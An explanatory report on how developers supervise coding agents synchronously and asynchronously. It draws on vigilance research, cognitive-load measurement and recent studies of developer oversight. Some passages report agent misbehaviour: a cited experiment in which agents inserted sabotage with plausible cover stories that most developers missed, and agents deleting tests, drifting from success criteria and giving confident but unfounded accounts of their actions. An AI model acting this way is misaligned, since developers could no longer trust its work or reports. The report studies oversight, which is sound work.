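# Synchronous and Asynchronous Work with Coding Agents: What Supervision Costs the Developer

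## What it means to work with a coding agent synchronously or asynchronously

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out programming tasks with little or no step-by-step direction. Given a description of the task, it plans an approach, searches the project's code, edits files, runs commands such as tests, and revises its work when the results are wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. Developers who use such agents write less code themselves and spend more time telling the agent what to build, following what it does, and checking its output.

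In synchronous work with a coding agent, the developer follows the agent's work as it happens and can correct it at any moment. In asynchronous work, the developer hands over the task, does something else and returns later to a result or a question. Both require the developer's attention, but at different times and for different things.

The shift toward supervision began before agents were common. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (Vella and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Among participants, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used an AI assistant. Vella and Blincoe propose the term "supervisory engineering work" for the tasks that have taken its place, which are directing the AI, evaluating its output and correcting its errors.

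### One bug fix, done both ways

A run is one stretch of agent work, from the developer's instruction until the agent stops. A program sends the instruction to a language model, along with a list of tools the model may use, such as tools for reading a file, changing a file or running a command. The model's output specifies a tool and its inputs. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. This loop repeats until the model produces a closing message or a question, the run reaches a limit on time or cost, or the developer stops it. Anything the developer types during the run is added to the same text and can change the steps that follow.

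Suppose a New York shop's monthly sales report leaves out orders from the last evening of the month. The database stores times in UTC, the international reference time, and the report ends the month at midnight UTC, which is still evening in New York.

Working synchronously, the developer describes the symptom to the agent and reads its output as it works. The agent finds the report code, writes a test that reproduces the missing orders, and says it will convert every stored time to New York time. The developer knows that the accounting system reads the same stored times, so they tell the agent to leave those alone and move only the report's cut-off. The agent drops the conversion, edits one function and runs the tests. The final check takes a minute because the developer has watched the agent make the change, but they have done almost nothing else since the run began.

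Working asynchronously, the developer describes the same symptom in the project's issue tracker, assigns it to an agent and turns to another task. The agent works on a copy of the project on a remote server. When it stops, it opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes that takes effect only once someone accepts it. The developer comes back two hours later and has to recall the bug, read the changes and work out why the agent made them. All the tests pass, but the pull request also converts every stored time in the database, because nobody had mentioned the accounting system. If the developer notices, they leave a comment and the agent runs again, but if they miss it, the error reaches the accounts.

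The agent made the same wrong assumption in both cases. In the synchronous run, the developer saw it before the agent wrote any code that depended on it, while in the asynchronous run, the developer had to find it in finished work that looked correct. But the second developer was free for two hours, and one more sentence in the issue might have prevented the mistake.

### Checkpoints and glances

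Most work falls between these two descriptions. One common arrangement puts a checkpoint at the start. *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026), a survey of current tools and working patterns, describes how Jules, Google's background agent, drafts a plan that the developer approves before the agent writes any code. In the bug fix above, such a plan would probably have included converting the stored times, and the developer could have removed that step and then left. Developers can also interrupt Jules mid-task, and they can steer the browser version of Claude Code during a run they are otherwise not following.

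Other developers check on the agent when they feel like it. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers working with their agents. One described reading the agent's output for a while, doing something else, and stopping the agent if something looked badly wrong at the next reading. Many runs are also too short for the developer to turn fully to other work. Osmani mentions a "doomscrolling gap" of two to five minutes in which the agent is busy and the developer has nothing to do.

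Whether the work is synchronous or asynchronous depends on where the developer's attention is during the run and whether they could still correct the agent in time if it went wrong, not on which product they use. A developer can work synchronously with a background agent by refreshing its log every thirty seconds, or asynchronously with a terminal agent by starting it and going to lunch.

In this report, "synchronous" and "asynchronous" describe the developer's work, but "asynchronous" can also describe how an agent runs commands. Many agents wait for each command to finish before taking the next step. Others start a slow test suite in the background and read documentation while it runs. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion (2026)*, a proposal for a new kind of runtime for language models, describes such event-driven agents, which start outside work, keep computing, and handle the results as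 they arrive. This shortens the run but doesn't directly affect whether the developer watches it. A developer can watch an agent the whole time it has five commands in progress, or walk away from one that does one thing at a time.

### From autocomplete to background agents

The earliest widely used AI coding tools only worked synchronously. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models (2025)* describes two main kinds of AI interface inside code editors. With inline suggestion, which GitHub Copilot made widely available in 2021, the tool predicts the next words or lines at the cursor and the developer accepts or ignores them. With conversational interaction, which spread after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the developer asks in ordinary language for code, an explanation or help with an error. In both cases the tool produces text within seconds and then does nothing until the developer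 acts, so supervision consists of judging one suggestion after another.

Agents that run commands and edit files on their own changed this, because a single instruction could now set off many steps. Developers still stayed closely involved with the early terminal agents. Osmani wrote in March 2026 that six months earlier, most developers worked with one assistant in a tight loop of prompting, waiting, reviewing and prompting again. Background agents let developers check in less often by doing the work on a remote machine and returning a pull request. GitHub now sells both kinds of agent under similar names. Copilot's agent mode works interactively inside the editor, while the Copilot coding agent takes an assigned issue and prepares a draft pull request without anyone present. Osmani calls a developer who works synchronously a conductor and one who coordinates several background agents an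 orchestrator.

Developers have kept habits from the earlier interactive tools. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users (2026)* cites Tang and colleagues' study of 11,579 sessions in AI-assisted code editors, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. This suits synchronous work, but a developer who leaves during the run must include those refinements in the first instruction or supply them afterward. The same paper cites Baumann and colleagues' analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions, in which only 44% of the agents' code survived into the final saved version of the project.

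It is hard to state how long an agent can work alone, because the best-known figure measures how long tasks take human experts, not how long the agent runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) explains that this figure, the "50% time horizon" from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, is the human completion time of software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A model released two and a half months earlier had a horizon of about five hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide because METR had few very long tasks and the newest models solved most of the tasks it had.

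METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) gives the new results. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. The models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

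Horizons are also shorter in everyday work than on benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates derived from METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A developer deciding whether to leave an agent unattended should probably give more weight to the internal data, since real projects resemble that work more than they resemble a benchmark. Even on the benchmark, a 50% horizon means that about half the attempts at tasks of that length fail, and the failures aren't labeled.

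In late 2026, an asynchronous run may last anything from a few minutes to several days, depending on the task and on how well the developer has prepared it. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, gives about 40 minutes per task on a test of operating ordinary computer programs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored lower. These were not coding tasks, but they illustrate that a more capable model can shorten the developer's absence for the same job. At the other extreme, in an online comment quoted by Park and colleagues, one developer described having agents running "for days without interruption".

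### Five stages of supervision, and seven

People supervised automatic systems long before coding agents existed. The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied operators of aircraft, power plants and robots, and called their work supervisory control, in which a person instructs an automated system, monitors it and intervenes, while the system carries out the task. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. One of their examples of supervisory control is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the button that overrides the automatic door.

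Sheridan's cycle has five steps. The supervisor plans, instructs the machine (Sheridan also says "teach"), monitors the execution, intervenes when necessary, and learns from the experience to plan better. Feedback runs through this cycle at three speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring happen within moments, a return from intervening to instructing takes longer, and lessons reach the next plan only after a long delay. The division into five steps is a convention, and an account from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society lists six functions, with the diagnosis of problems as a separate step. Sheridan and Hennessy note in passing that a supervisor's behaviour tends to be intermittent and that no supervisor can be aware of everything that happens in a complex system, so even in a control room, a supervisor following the machine misses some of what it does.

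Park and colleagues examined how well this model fits coding agents. They studied 19 developers, each with at least three years of experience. Each developer spent about 40 minutes working with their usual agents on a task from an ongoing project, thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise the agents. After eight sessions, the researchers drafted a common framework. They compared it with each of the remaining eleven sessions, removing one stage and adding one loop. The final framework has seven stages.

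| Stage | What the developer does | Nearest part of Sheridan's cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Writes down goals, limits and criteria for success | Plan, together with the first instruction |
| Monitor | Follows the agent's reasoning, commands and edits during the run | Monitor |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and attends to something else | No separate step |
| Review | Reads the finished changes, runs tests, tries out the feature | The assessing part of Monitor |
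| Teach | Sends a further instruction after finding a fault in Review | Teach, after an intervention |
| Manual Fix | Corrects the code by hand | Intervene |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that guide later runs | Learn |

Instructing has merged into planning because a coding agent can act directly on a plan in ordinary language, whereas Sheridan's operators first had to translate their plans into commands. The stages also form loops. Teach leads back to monitoring or waiting, and Manual Fix leads back to Review. A developer who sees a fundamental problem while monitoring stops the run and plans again. Sheridan and Hennessy had already described why people turn to Manual Fix: an operator who distrusts the automation spends extra time checking it, and past some point would rather do the job alone, and is more efficient doing so.

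Wait became a separate stage because the participants insisted that it differed from monitoring. In Sheridan's model, the person monitors the machine for as long as it executes. Several developers instead left the agent running and did other things, and they did not regard this as lax monitoring. One planned and handed over the next task, while another did other work or watched YouTube. A plausible reason coding permits this is that a mistake in a proposed change usually does no damage until someone accepts it, whereas a pilot must immediately correct an aircraft that drifts off course. However, an agent with access to live systems can do harm during a run.

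Review became a separate stage from Monitor for a related reason. Sheridan's operator judges a process while watching it, but a coding agent produces finished work that somebody has to compare with what they wanted. One participant explained that a plan cannot hold all of the developer's intent, so the agent fills the gaps by guessing, and the guesses become visible only during review. Developers rarely finish a review in one pass. For example, another participant first counted how many tests passed and then clicked through the feature at random, trying to break it.

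In these terms, the developer in the synchronous bug fix went from Plan to Monitor to a short Review, and made the correction during Monitor. In the asynchronous one, the developer went from Plan to Wait to a long Review, and then to Teach if they caught the mistake.

The framework is based on tasks short enough to fit into 40 minutes, which left little room for a long absence, so the participants described their longer runs mostly from memory. They were also thinking aloud under observation, which may have made them watch the agent more closely than usual. They had seen Sheridan's diagram before they drew their own, so their departures from it on Wait and Review are stronger evidence than their agreement with it on Plan and Monitor.

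### What developers discuss on Reddit

Park and colleagues also collected 41,757 posts from 17 May to 17 August 2026 from three Reddit forums, two devoted to Claude Code and Codex and one to experienced developers. After removing unsuitable posts, they used a language model to discard irrelevant ones and mark passages that concerned any of the seven stages. They kept the 102 threads with the most marked passages, which contained 12,912 comments. Three researchers then read a random 30 threads closely and settled on 1,114 excerpts. Review accounted for 366 of them, Update Assets for 230, Plan for 204, Teach for 127, Wait for 74, Monitor for 73 and Manual Fix for 40.

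The counts are good evidence that reviewing takes up much of the discussion, but they can't show that it takes five times as much effort as monitoring. That would require timings or measurements of load. Each excerpt shows only that somebody wrote about a stage, and people write about what is contested, what went wrong, or what they have advice on. Three hours of waiting may produce one sentence or none. The sample adds to the problem because threads were selected for containing many taggable passages, which favours stages with a lot of technique to describe. Under the tagging instructions, the counts also include recommendations as well as things people had done, and supervision that a developer had passed on to another agent or an automatic check. A comment about a second AI model that reviews all the code therefore adds to the Review total, although its author may have set up that arrangement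 to review less.

Park and colleagues found three demands on developers that recur from stage to stage. The first is to keep the agent's work in line with what the developer meant. During a run, developers watch for the agent changing its own success criteria, and in Review they look for extra work that was never in the plan. A long series of corrections can itself cause drift, because the agent "starts building on its own previous assumptions". The second demand is to enforce quality in code that already works, since it may still be repetitive or needlessly defensive. The third is to keep understanding a codebase that they are no longer writing. Some developers monitor runs mainly for this understanding rather than to catch errors. One liked to read the code and talk with the model during the run to follow what was happening and stay engaged. A developer who leaves during the run has to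 get that understanding from Review.

Developers cope partly by planning more carefully, so that there is less to correct later. They also hand some of the supervision to software. One had other agents watch for any agent that got stuck. Another installed a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, to run the most relevant test after every edit and send failures back to the agent. Developers also write down what they would otherwise have to repeat. One keeps a file of every mistake the agent has made. Another has the agent record the state of the work and the next steps before a break, as a reminder for when the developer returns. The study did not measure the time spent building and maintaining these hooks and files, so it does not show whether total effort falls.

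### How researchers measure cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand that a task places on working memory and attention. Researchers can't measure it directly, so they estimate it from what people report, how they perform or how their bodies react. Kuo, Morris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synthetic TLX* that the concept draws on two research traditions. Engineers and applied psychologists who worked on aircraft used "workload" to mean how demanding a person finds a task. Cognitive load theory, from educational psychology, separates intrinsic load, which comes from the complexity of the material, from extraneous load, which comes from how the material is presented. In the bug fix, reasoning about time zones is intrinsic load, while searching a long agent log for the one step that matters is extraneous load that a better interface could remove.

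The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which NASA researchers developed in the 1980s. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration, each from 0 to 100 in steps of five. In the original version, they also weighted the six scales by importance. Most researchers now skip the weighting and add up or compare the raw ratings. No score marks the point of overload, so ratings are most useful for comparing different ways of working when the same people do comparable tasks.

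Because the ratings come afterwards, they depend on memory, and a single number for a whole run can hide changes during it. Forty dull minutes with one moment of alarm might receive the same score as forty minutes of steady reading. Some surveys are even coarser. Vella and Blincoe asked about cognitive load in one item, on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". The answers can show a change in load, but not whether it came from instructing the AI, following it or checking its code.

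Performance measures don't rely on memory. The simplest are completion time and error rate, but a person can keep both steady by trying harder, which hides the strain. Researchers can instead add a secondary task, such as pressing a key whenever a tone sounds. Responses to the tone should slow down if the main task takes up more attention. However, the secondary task can add to the load it is meant to measure. A developer who works on something else while a coding agent runs also has a second task already, so responding to a tone would be a third.

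Physiological measures can track mental load from moment to moment. An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long, and how wide the pupils are. Pupils tend to widen with mental effort, but they also react to light, such as when a person switches from a dark terminal to a bright web page. Looking at a line of code also does not prove that the person has understood it. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, which also pick up signals from blinks and tense facial muscles. Kuo and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on which bodily signals are most reliable, and that the equipment is not widely accessible.

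All of these methods work best on a task that has a clear beginning and end and that a person does in one sitting. Synchronous work more or less fits this description, but an asynchronous bug fix may consist of ten minutes of writing, two hours of other work and twenty minutes of review, and a researcher has to decide which of these to measure. A questionnaire about the review alone would leave out the writing, as well as any time during the two hours when the developer was distracted from the other work by wondering whether the agent had got stuck.

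## Watching an agent while it runs

In the synchronous bug fix, the developer prevented the mistake by noticing one sentence in the agent's output about converting every stored time. Nothing set that sentence apart from the text around it, and a developer who looked away for a few seconds could have missed it. Psychologists have studied this kind of work, watching a machine for a rare event that calls for action, since the Second World War. They have found that people do it unreliably and find it tiring. It is less clear how far these findings apply to a developer reading an agent's output.

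### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were highly trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force wanted to know why, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the task he used. For two hours, participants watched a fine line, like a clock hand, move in regular steps against a plain white background, and reported its occasional double jumps.

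*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Research Council in the early 1990s, reports that detection accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly until the end. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Later experimenters found it in many other tasks. It was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. In especially demanding tasks, it appeared within the first few minutes.

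People can report a smaller share of signals as a watch goes on without becoming worse at telling signals from other events. False alarms also become rarer, which suggests that people grow more reluctant to report anything. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from a loss of sensitivity. It defines sensitivity, written d′, as z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of signals a person reports, F is the share of other events they wrongly report, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. If someone reports 80% of signals and 10% of other events at first, then 60% and 3% an hour later, d′ is about 2.1 both times, so the person discriminates as well as before but requires stronger evidence to report a signal.

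Many experiments have shown this pattern, and the review chapter suggests that people may simply be learning how rare the signals are. Sensitivity itself seems to decline only in very demanding tasks, where signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly, or the person has to hold something in memory.

People detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when the ordinary events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, because they can't rest between them.

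### Exhaustion or boredom

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) concluded in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that monitoring is hard mental work. They reviewed studies of different monitoring tasks, people's workload ratings, brain measures and stress. Psychologists had long thought monitoring was easy, and attributed the decline in people's performance over time to understimulation, which lowers arousal. In the studies reviewed, vigilance tasks left people less engaged and more distressed, and both effects grew with the difficulty of the task. Warm and colleagues expected the same of most systems that need a human monitor, particularly those with automated parts.

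On this account, sustained monitoring uses up a person's limited capacity for processing information faster than they can restore it. Grier et al. (2003) also think the high workload ratings fit declining resources better than falling arousal. Helton and Russell (2015) add that the resource theory concerns specific executive processes, which control attention and action, rather than a general reserve of willpower.

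The competing explanation is that people have too little to do. Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues (2008) describe it as a withdrawal of supervisory attention, caused by the low arousal that comes with too little work. The person is still looking at the display but is thinking about something else. Hemmerich and colleagues note that this is a particular risk when signals are hard to notice, the task is simple and staying with it brings little immediate reward.

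The effect of event rate favours the resource account, since a bored person should benefit from having more to look at. The finding that distress rises with difficulty also favours it. But the review chapter describes a series of experiments in which people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decrement, although they missed signals throughout. This is hard to explain if monitoring exhausts a fixed supply. Mackworth found that amphetamine reduced the decrement, which fits the boredom account, but later researchers found no reliable link between performance and simple measures of arousal such as heart rate.

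Adding complexity doesn't always help either. In another experiment, participants had three displays to watch, and their performance declined from the first signal. Later researchers found that extra mental demand helped only up to a low level, beyond which the decrement returned. Neither account explains all these results, and some psychologists have tried to combine the two.

The dispute affects how developers should watch a coding agent. If monitoring exhausts people, a developer should watch in short stretches and have less to read, but if it bores them, they may need more to do during the run, like the developer in Park and colleagues' study who talked with the model to stay engaged. Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved detection, and these could help in either case.

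### Reliable machines and complacent supervisors

Mackworth's participants watched for a signal on a display that served no other purpose. Supervising an automated system creates further problems because the machine usually does the job well.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described some of the problems with supervising automation in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator therefore has to handle the hardest situations with less practice at the routine work. Vella and Blincoe quote Bainbridge's description of a job reduced to monitoring as "very boring but very responsible".

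Complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually worked, and it can develop without any decision to be careless. According to the review chapter, people who first practise with frequent signals later detect more of them than people who practise with rare ones, whatever the rate in the later test. By analogy, a developer who has followed forty runs without seeing a serious mistake has had little practice at spotting one. If the next run contains a mistake, they may notice something odd but assume the agent had a good reason for it. This becomes more likely as agents improve, because the developer sees fewer mistakes to practise on.

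*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Ye and colleagues with more than 100 developers, 94% of whom failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Ye and colleagues attributed 11% of the failures to trust built up through routine use and 67% to minimal review of the code. The 11% probably understates the role of trust, since developers who trust an agent have less reason to review its code. But the experiment used deliberate sabotage, sometimes with a plausible cover story, so it can't show how often developers overlook ordinary mistakes.

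Even a supervisor who notices that something has gone wrong may struggle to take over. According to Vella and Blincoe, Endsley and Kiris found that people were slower to take over when an automated decision aid failed. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to switching from working on the problem to watching someone or something else work on it, which puts the person "out of the loop". The automation also didn't reduce the workload that participants reported.

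Supervisors who are out of the loop lose situation awareness, the understanding of what a system is doing, what that means and what it will probably do next. A developer can watch an agent edit five files without having worked out which files needed changing. They know what the agent is doing but can't tell whether the next edit makes sense. If the agent then gets stuck, they have to start the reasoning they would already have done if they had been writing the code themselves.

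Long and colleagues saw a related effect when they gave 16 developers a dashboard that summarised the progress of several agents. The developers found it easier to notice when an agent needed attention, but their sense of control did not improve significantly (3.94 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale). Two of them said that checking each agent by hand had made them work out again what it was doing, which refreshed their memory. Another described using the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". These remarks suggest that some of the tedious work of following an agent helps the developer stay ready to correct it, though they come from short sessions and the study did not measure how well anyone understood the code.

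### Output speed and reading speed

Mackworth's participants had almost nothing to look at, but a developer who follows a coding agent gets text faster than they can read it. Long and colleagues put the agents' output at 33.9 to 46.8 tokens per second and average adult reading speed at about 5.3 tokens per second. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word on average.

Coding agents produce text roughly six to nine times as fast as people read it. For *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected about 4,300 sessions from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. The median output speed was 46.8 tokens per second for Claude and 33.9 for Codex. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) analysed 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction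 at 238 words per minute. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 317 tokens per minute, or 5.3 per second.

This ratio is too high for a whole run. Zhu and colleagues calculated the speeds only for the time when the model was generating text, but the agents spent about 60% of their response time running tools. The agents produced 186.9 million tokens in 2,783 hours of response time, which works out to about 19 tokens per second. That count also includes reasoning that is only available in encrypted form, which made up 41% of Codex's output. The logs don't include the share for Claude. If Claude's share is similar, the readable output averages about 11 tokens per second, or twice the reading speed.

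But the developer could read more than the agent's own output. The median step in the data produced 214 tokens of output and added 875 tokens of new input, mostly tool results such as file contents and test logs. The output also contains a lot of code, which usually takes longer to understand than ordinary prose. Long and colleagues cite a blog post's estimate that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code per minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. They also cite an Anthropic figure of about 3,200 words of output for a single user task. At Brysbaert's reading speed, that would take more than 13 minutes to read, while the average request in Zhu and colleagues' data took the agent 4.3 minutes.

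So nobody watching an agent run at full speed reads everything. Long and colleagues cite research in which developers frequently skimmed or ignored long records of an agent's steps. They had to guess which parts deserved attention, and the vigilance research suggests they might guess wrong. When a signal can appear in several places, people look mainly where they expect it and detect fewer signals overall. In the bug fix, a developer who expected trouble in the report code might have read those edits carefully and skimmed the agent's remarks about the database.

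Watching an agent is easier than watching Mackworth's clock in at least one respect, because a developer can scroll back through the text on the screen or in a log, whereas a double jump of the clock's hand was over in a moment. The output also comes in bursts. In Zhu and colleagues' data, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of the time spent on tools. A developer could catch up on reading during a slow test suite, but that is also when they are most tempted to do something else.

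### How much of the laboratory evidence applies

Most agent runs are too short for the classic vigilance decrement. In Zhu and colleagues' data, half of all requests finished within 38 seconds and 90% within 6.4 minutes, so the developer would usually stop watching before the decline Mackworth measured set in. Writing the next instruction or answering a permission prompt also provides a break from monitoring. However, 1% of requests took 44 minutes or longer, and the data end in June 2026. Newer agents can take on longer tasks, and a developer following one of those runs from start to finish is in much the same position as the radar operators.

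Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish vigilance, in which a person waits for rare events, from sustained attention, in which they continuously process many things. Their example of vigilance is driving on a long, empty highway, and their example of sustained attention is driving through a city at rush hour. Watching a coding agent combines features of both, because the developer always has something to process but the mistakes that matter may be rare.

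The event rate of an agent's output depends on what counts as an event. In the vigilance experiments, a slow rate might be 5 events per minute and a fast one 30. An average request in Zhu and colleagues' data involved 10.8 tool calls in 4.3 minutes, or about 2.5 per minute, which is slow. But the calls arrive at irregular intervals, and each can come with hundreds of tokens of text. If every statement or changed line counts as an event, the rate is far higher than in any of these experiments.

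An agent's mistake is also harder to define than the double jump in Mackworth's laboratory, because a developer may not know in advance what to look for. They have to compare each step with the goal, the rest of the code and whatever they know about the project, and a wrong assumption can look as reasonable as a right one. The review chapter reports real losses of sensitivity under these conditions, when signals are weak, events are fast and the task loads memory. But some experiments with complex displays found no decrement, so the laboratory evidence does not settle whether developers get worse at noticing mistakes during a long run. An experimenter could test this by planting mistakes at different points in long runs and recording which ones developers catch while they watch.

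Experience may help developers catch some mistakes. The review chapter describes an experiment in which participants practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, and then performed it steadily throughout the session. Performance declined only on tasks that still needed deliberate effort. A developer who has seen agents delete tests many times might recognise a deleted test automatically. The accounting problem in the bug fix would still require deliberate thought, because it depended on how two particular systems used the same data.

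Vella and Blincoe make a more basic objection to applying the older research. They argue that supervising AI-generated code is active work, whereas much of the research attributes the costs of automation to passive monitoring. AI-generated code usually lacks the fixed target that an industrial process has, so the engineer has to judge each case. The engineer also decides with each prompt which parts of the work to hand over, rather than having a system designer divide the work.

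This objection is convincing for the work that Vella and Blincoe studied. At the time of their surveys, the tools participants used most were GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, which mostly stopped after each response, so engineers rarely had to watch for long without doing anything. An agent that runs for forty minutes requires the same active work before and after the run, but during it the developer may have nothing to do except follow along. Vella and Blincoe point out that agents would place further demands on engineers, who need to see what an agent is doing and when it has drifted from the problem.

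Whether watching is active depends partly on how the developer does it. Someone who tries to predict which file the agent will change next is still working on the problem, even without typing anything. Comparing every edit with a mental plan is probably more tiring than letting the text scroll by, but it should keep the developer closer to the problem.

### What developers do during a run

Many developers avoid these difficulties by hardly watching at all. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, nearly all of whom used agents several times a week for professional work. They identified four forms of oversight:

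- A priori control sets limits before the task begins, for example with a list of things the agent may never delete.
- In co-planning, the developer works out an approach with the agent and divides the task into smaller pieces.
- Real-time monitoring consists of following the agent's actions or reasoning as it works and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review takes place after the run, when the developer checks and corrects the result.

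Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterward and rarely monitored it in real time. Most never made a point of reading the agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it or at the action logs usually just glanced at them. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that this was because developers had already divided the work into small tasks, which the agent finished so quickly that there was little to gain by watching it instead of waiting for the result. They did not test this explanation.

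When developers did notice a problem during a run, they often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run or too many turns in the conversation. One participant had learned to expect unrequested changes after 30 minutes to an hour with the same agent. These signs take almost no effort to check, but a developer relying on them would miss a mistake that the agent makes quickly and without apparent difficulty, as in the bug fix.

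Close monitoring also had limited benefits for the participants. One estimated that the agent's stated reasons for a change were wrong 10% of the time, and that it stated them just as confidently when they were. Others found that they couldn't reliably redirect an agent during a run, and one usually had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If a correction requires a restart, catching the mistake early saves the time the rest of the run would have taken, but the work already done is still lost.

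Twelve of the 17 participants in these interviews worked at Microsoft, as did Dhanorkar and colleagues. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when agents could handle only much shorter tasks than those of late 2026. The four forms also partly reflect the interview questions, which asked what developers did before, during and after a run. Still, the low rate of monitoring doesn't seem peculiar to this group. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents for *From Watching to Steering*, and most of them also reviewed the work after it was finished. The others followed intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky.

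Yan and colleagues' participants were suspicious of the agents' own summaries, which described actions without evidence that the agent had taken them. They preferred to see the actions and their results. Developers who distrust the summaries have to go back to the commands and edits, so it is harder to save time by reading only the summaries. Yan and colleagues built a tool that displays these steps as a structured trace instead of one long log. In a controlled study, people who used it understood runs and diagnosed errors more accurately and efficiently than people who used ordinary logs.

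Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, recorded the screens of ten experienced developers in March 2026 rather than relying on interviews, which depend on what people remember about their habits. The developers used GitHub Copilot to add a series of features to an unfamiliar web application of about 67,000 lines, in sessions of up to two hours and 15 minutes. Qiao and colleagues assigned every moment to one of 14 activities. They counted time as monitoring when a developer appeared to be watching the agent read files, edit code or run commands. Reading the agent's replies and reviewing its finished changes were separate categories.

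After the first two tasks, the developers also explained how they had worked and how their code functioned. Qiao and colleagues grouped them by how many tests their code passed and how good these explanations were.

| Group | Developers | Share of session spent monitoring | Tests passed, out of 136 | Understanding score, out of 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 24.7% | 104.5 | 10.8 |
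| Close Steerer | 1 | 38.0% | 31 | 10 |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 | 11.7% | 112 | 0 |
| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 11.3% | 43.5 | 8.5 |

The ten developers spent an average of about 19% of the session monitoring. Monitoring time had no clear connection with the number of tests passed. The Hands-off Delegator passed more tests than the average Watchful Director with less than half the monitoring, while the Close Steerer watched a great deal but made little progress. Monitoring had a stronger connection with understanding, as the five developers with the higher understanding scores spent an average of 16 percentage points more of their time monitoring than the other five. The Hands-off Delegator, whose code passed 112 tests, told the researchers, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files."

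This fits the prediction from out-of-the-loop research, but the evidence is thin. Two developers who monitored for nearly 40% of their sessions account for about half of the 16-point difference. Apart from the Hands-off Delegator's zero, the groups' understanding scores were fairly close. The study also can't show that monitoring caused better understanding, because developers who want to understand the code may watch more. Qiao and colleagues present the groups as descriptions of these ten people, not as general types.

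The recordings can't show how closely the developers were watching, either. Someone may leave the agent's pane open while looking elsewhere, so Qiao and colleagues warn that the monitoring figures may overstate attention. Eye tracking could make the estimate more accurate. The setting probably also encouraged watching, since the developers were in a recorded session with one series of tasks to complete. At their own desks, they would have had other work to do while the agent ran.

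## Approving, answering and correcting during a run

Watching a run is useful only if the developer can act on what they see. The developer needs to respond during a run when the agent asks for permission, when it asks a question about the task, or when the developer notices a mistake. Each response may take only a few typed words, but the three require different work from the developer.

### Three reasons to respond

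A permission prompt is hard to miss because the agent stops until someone answers it. The prompt shows a single action, such as a command that deletes a folder, and the developer accepts or refuses. To judge the action, the developer needs to know what it does, what it could damage and whether the task requires it, which the prompt alone often doesn't show. In the bug fix, a developer who had missed the agent's remark about converting every stored time might well approve a script that does this. After a refusal, the developer also has to check what the agent tries instead.

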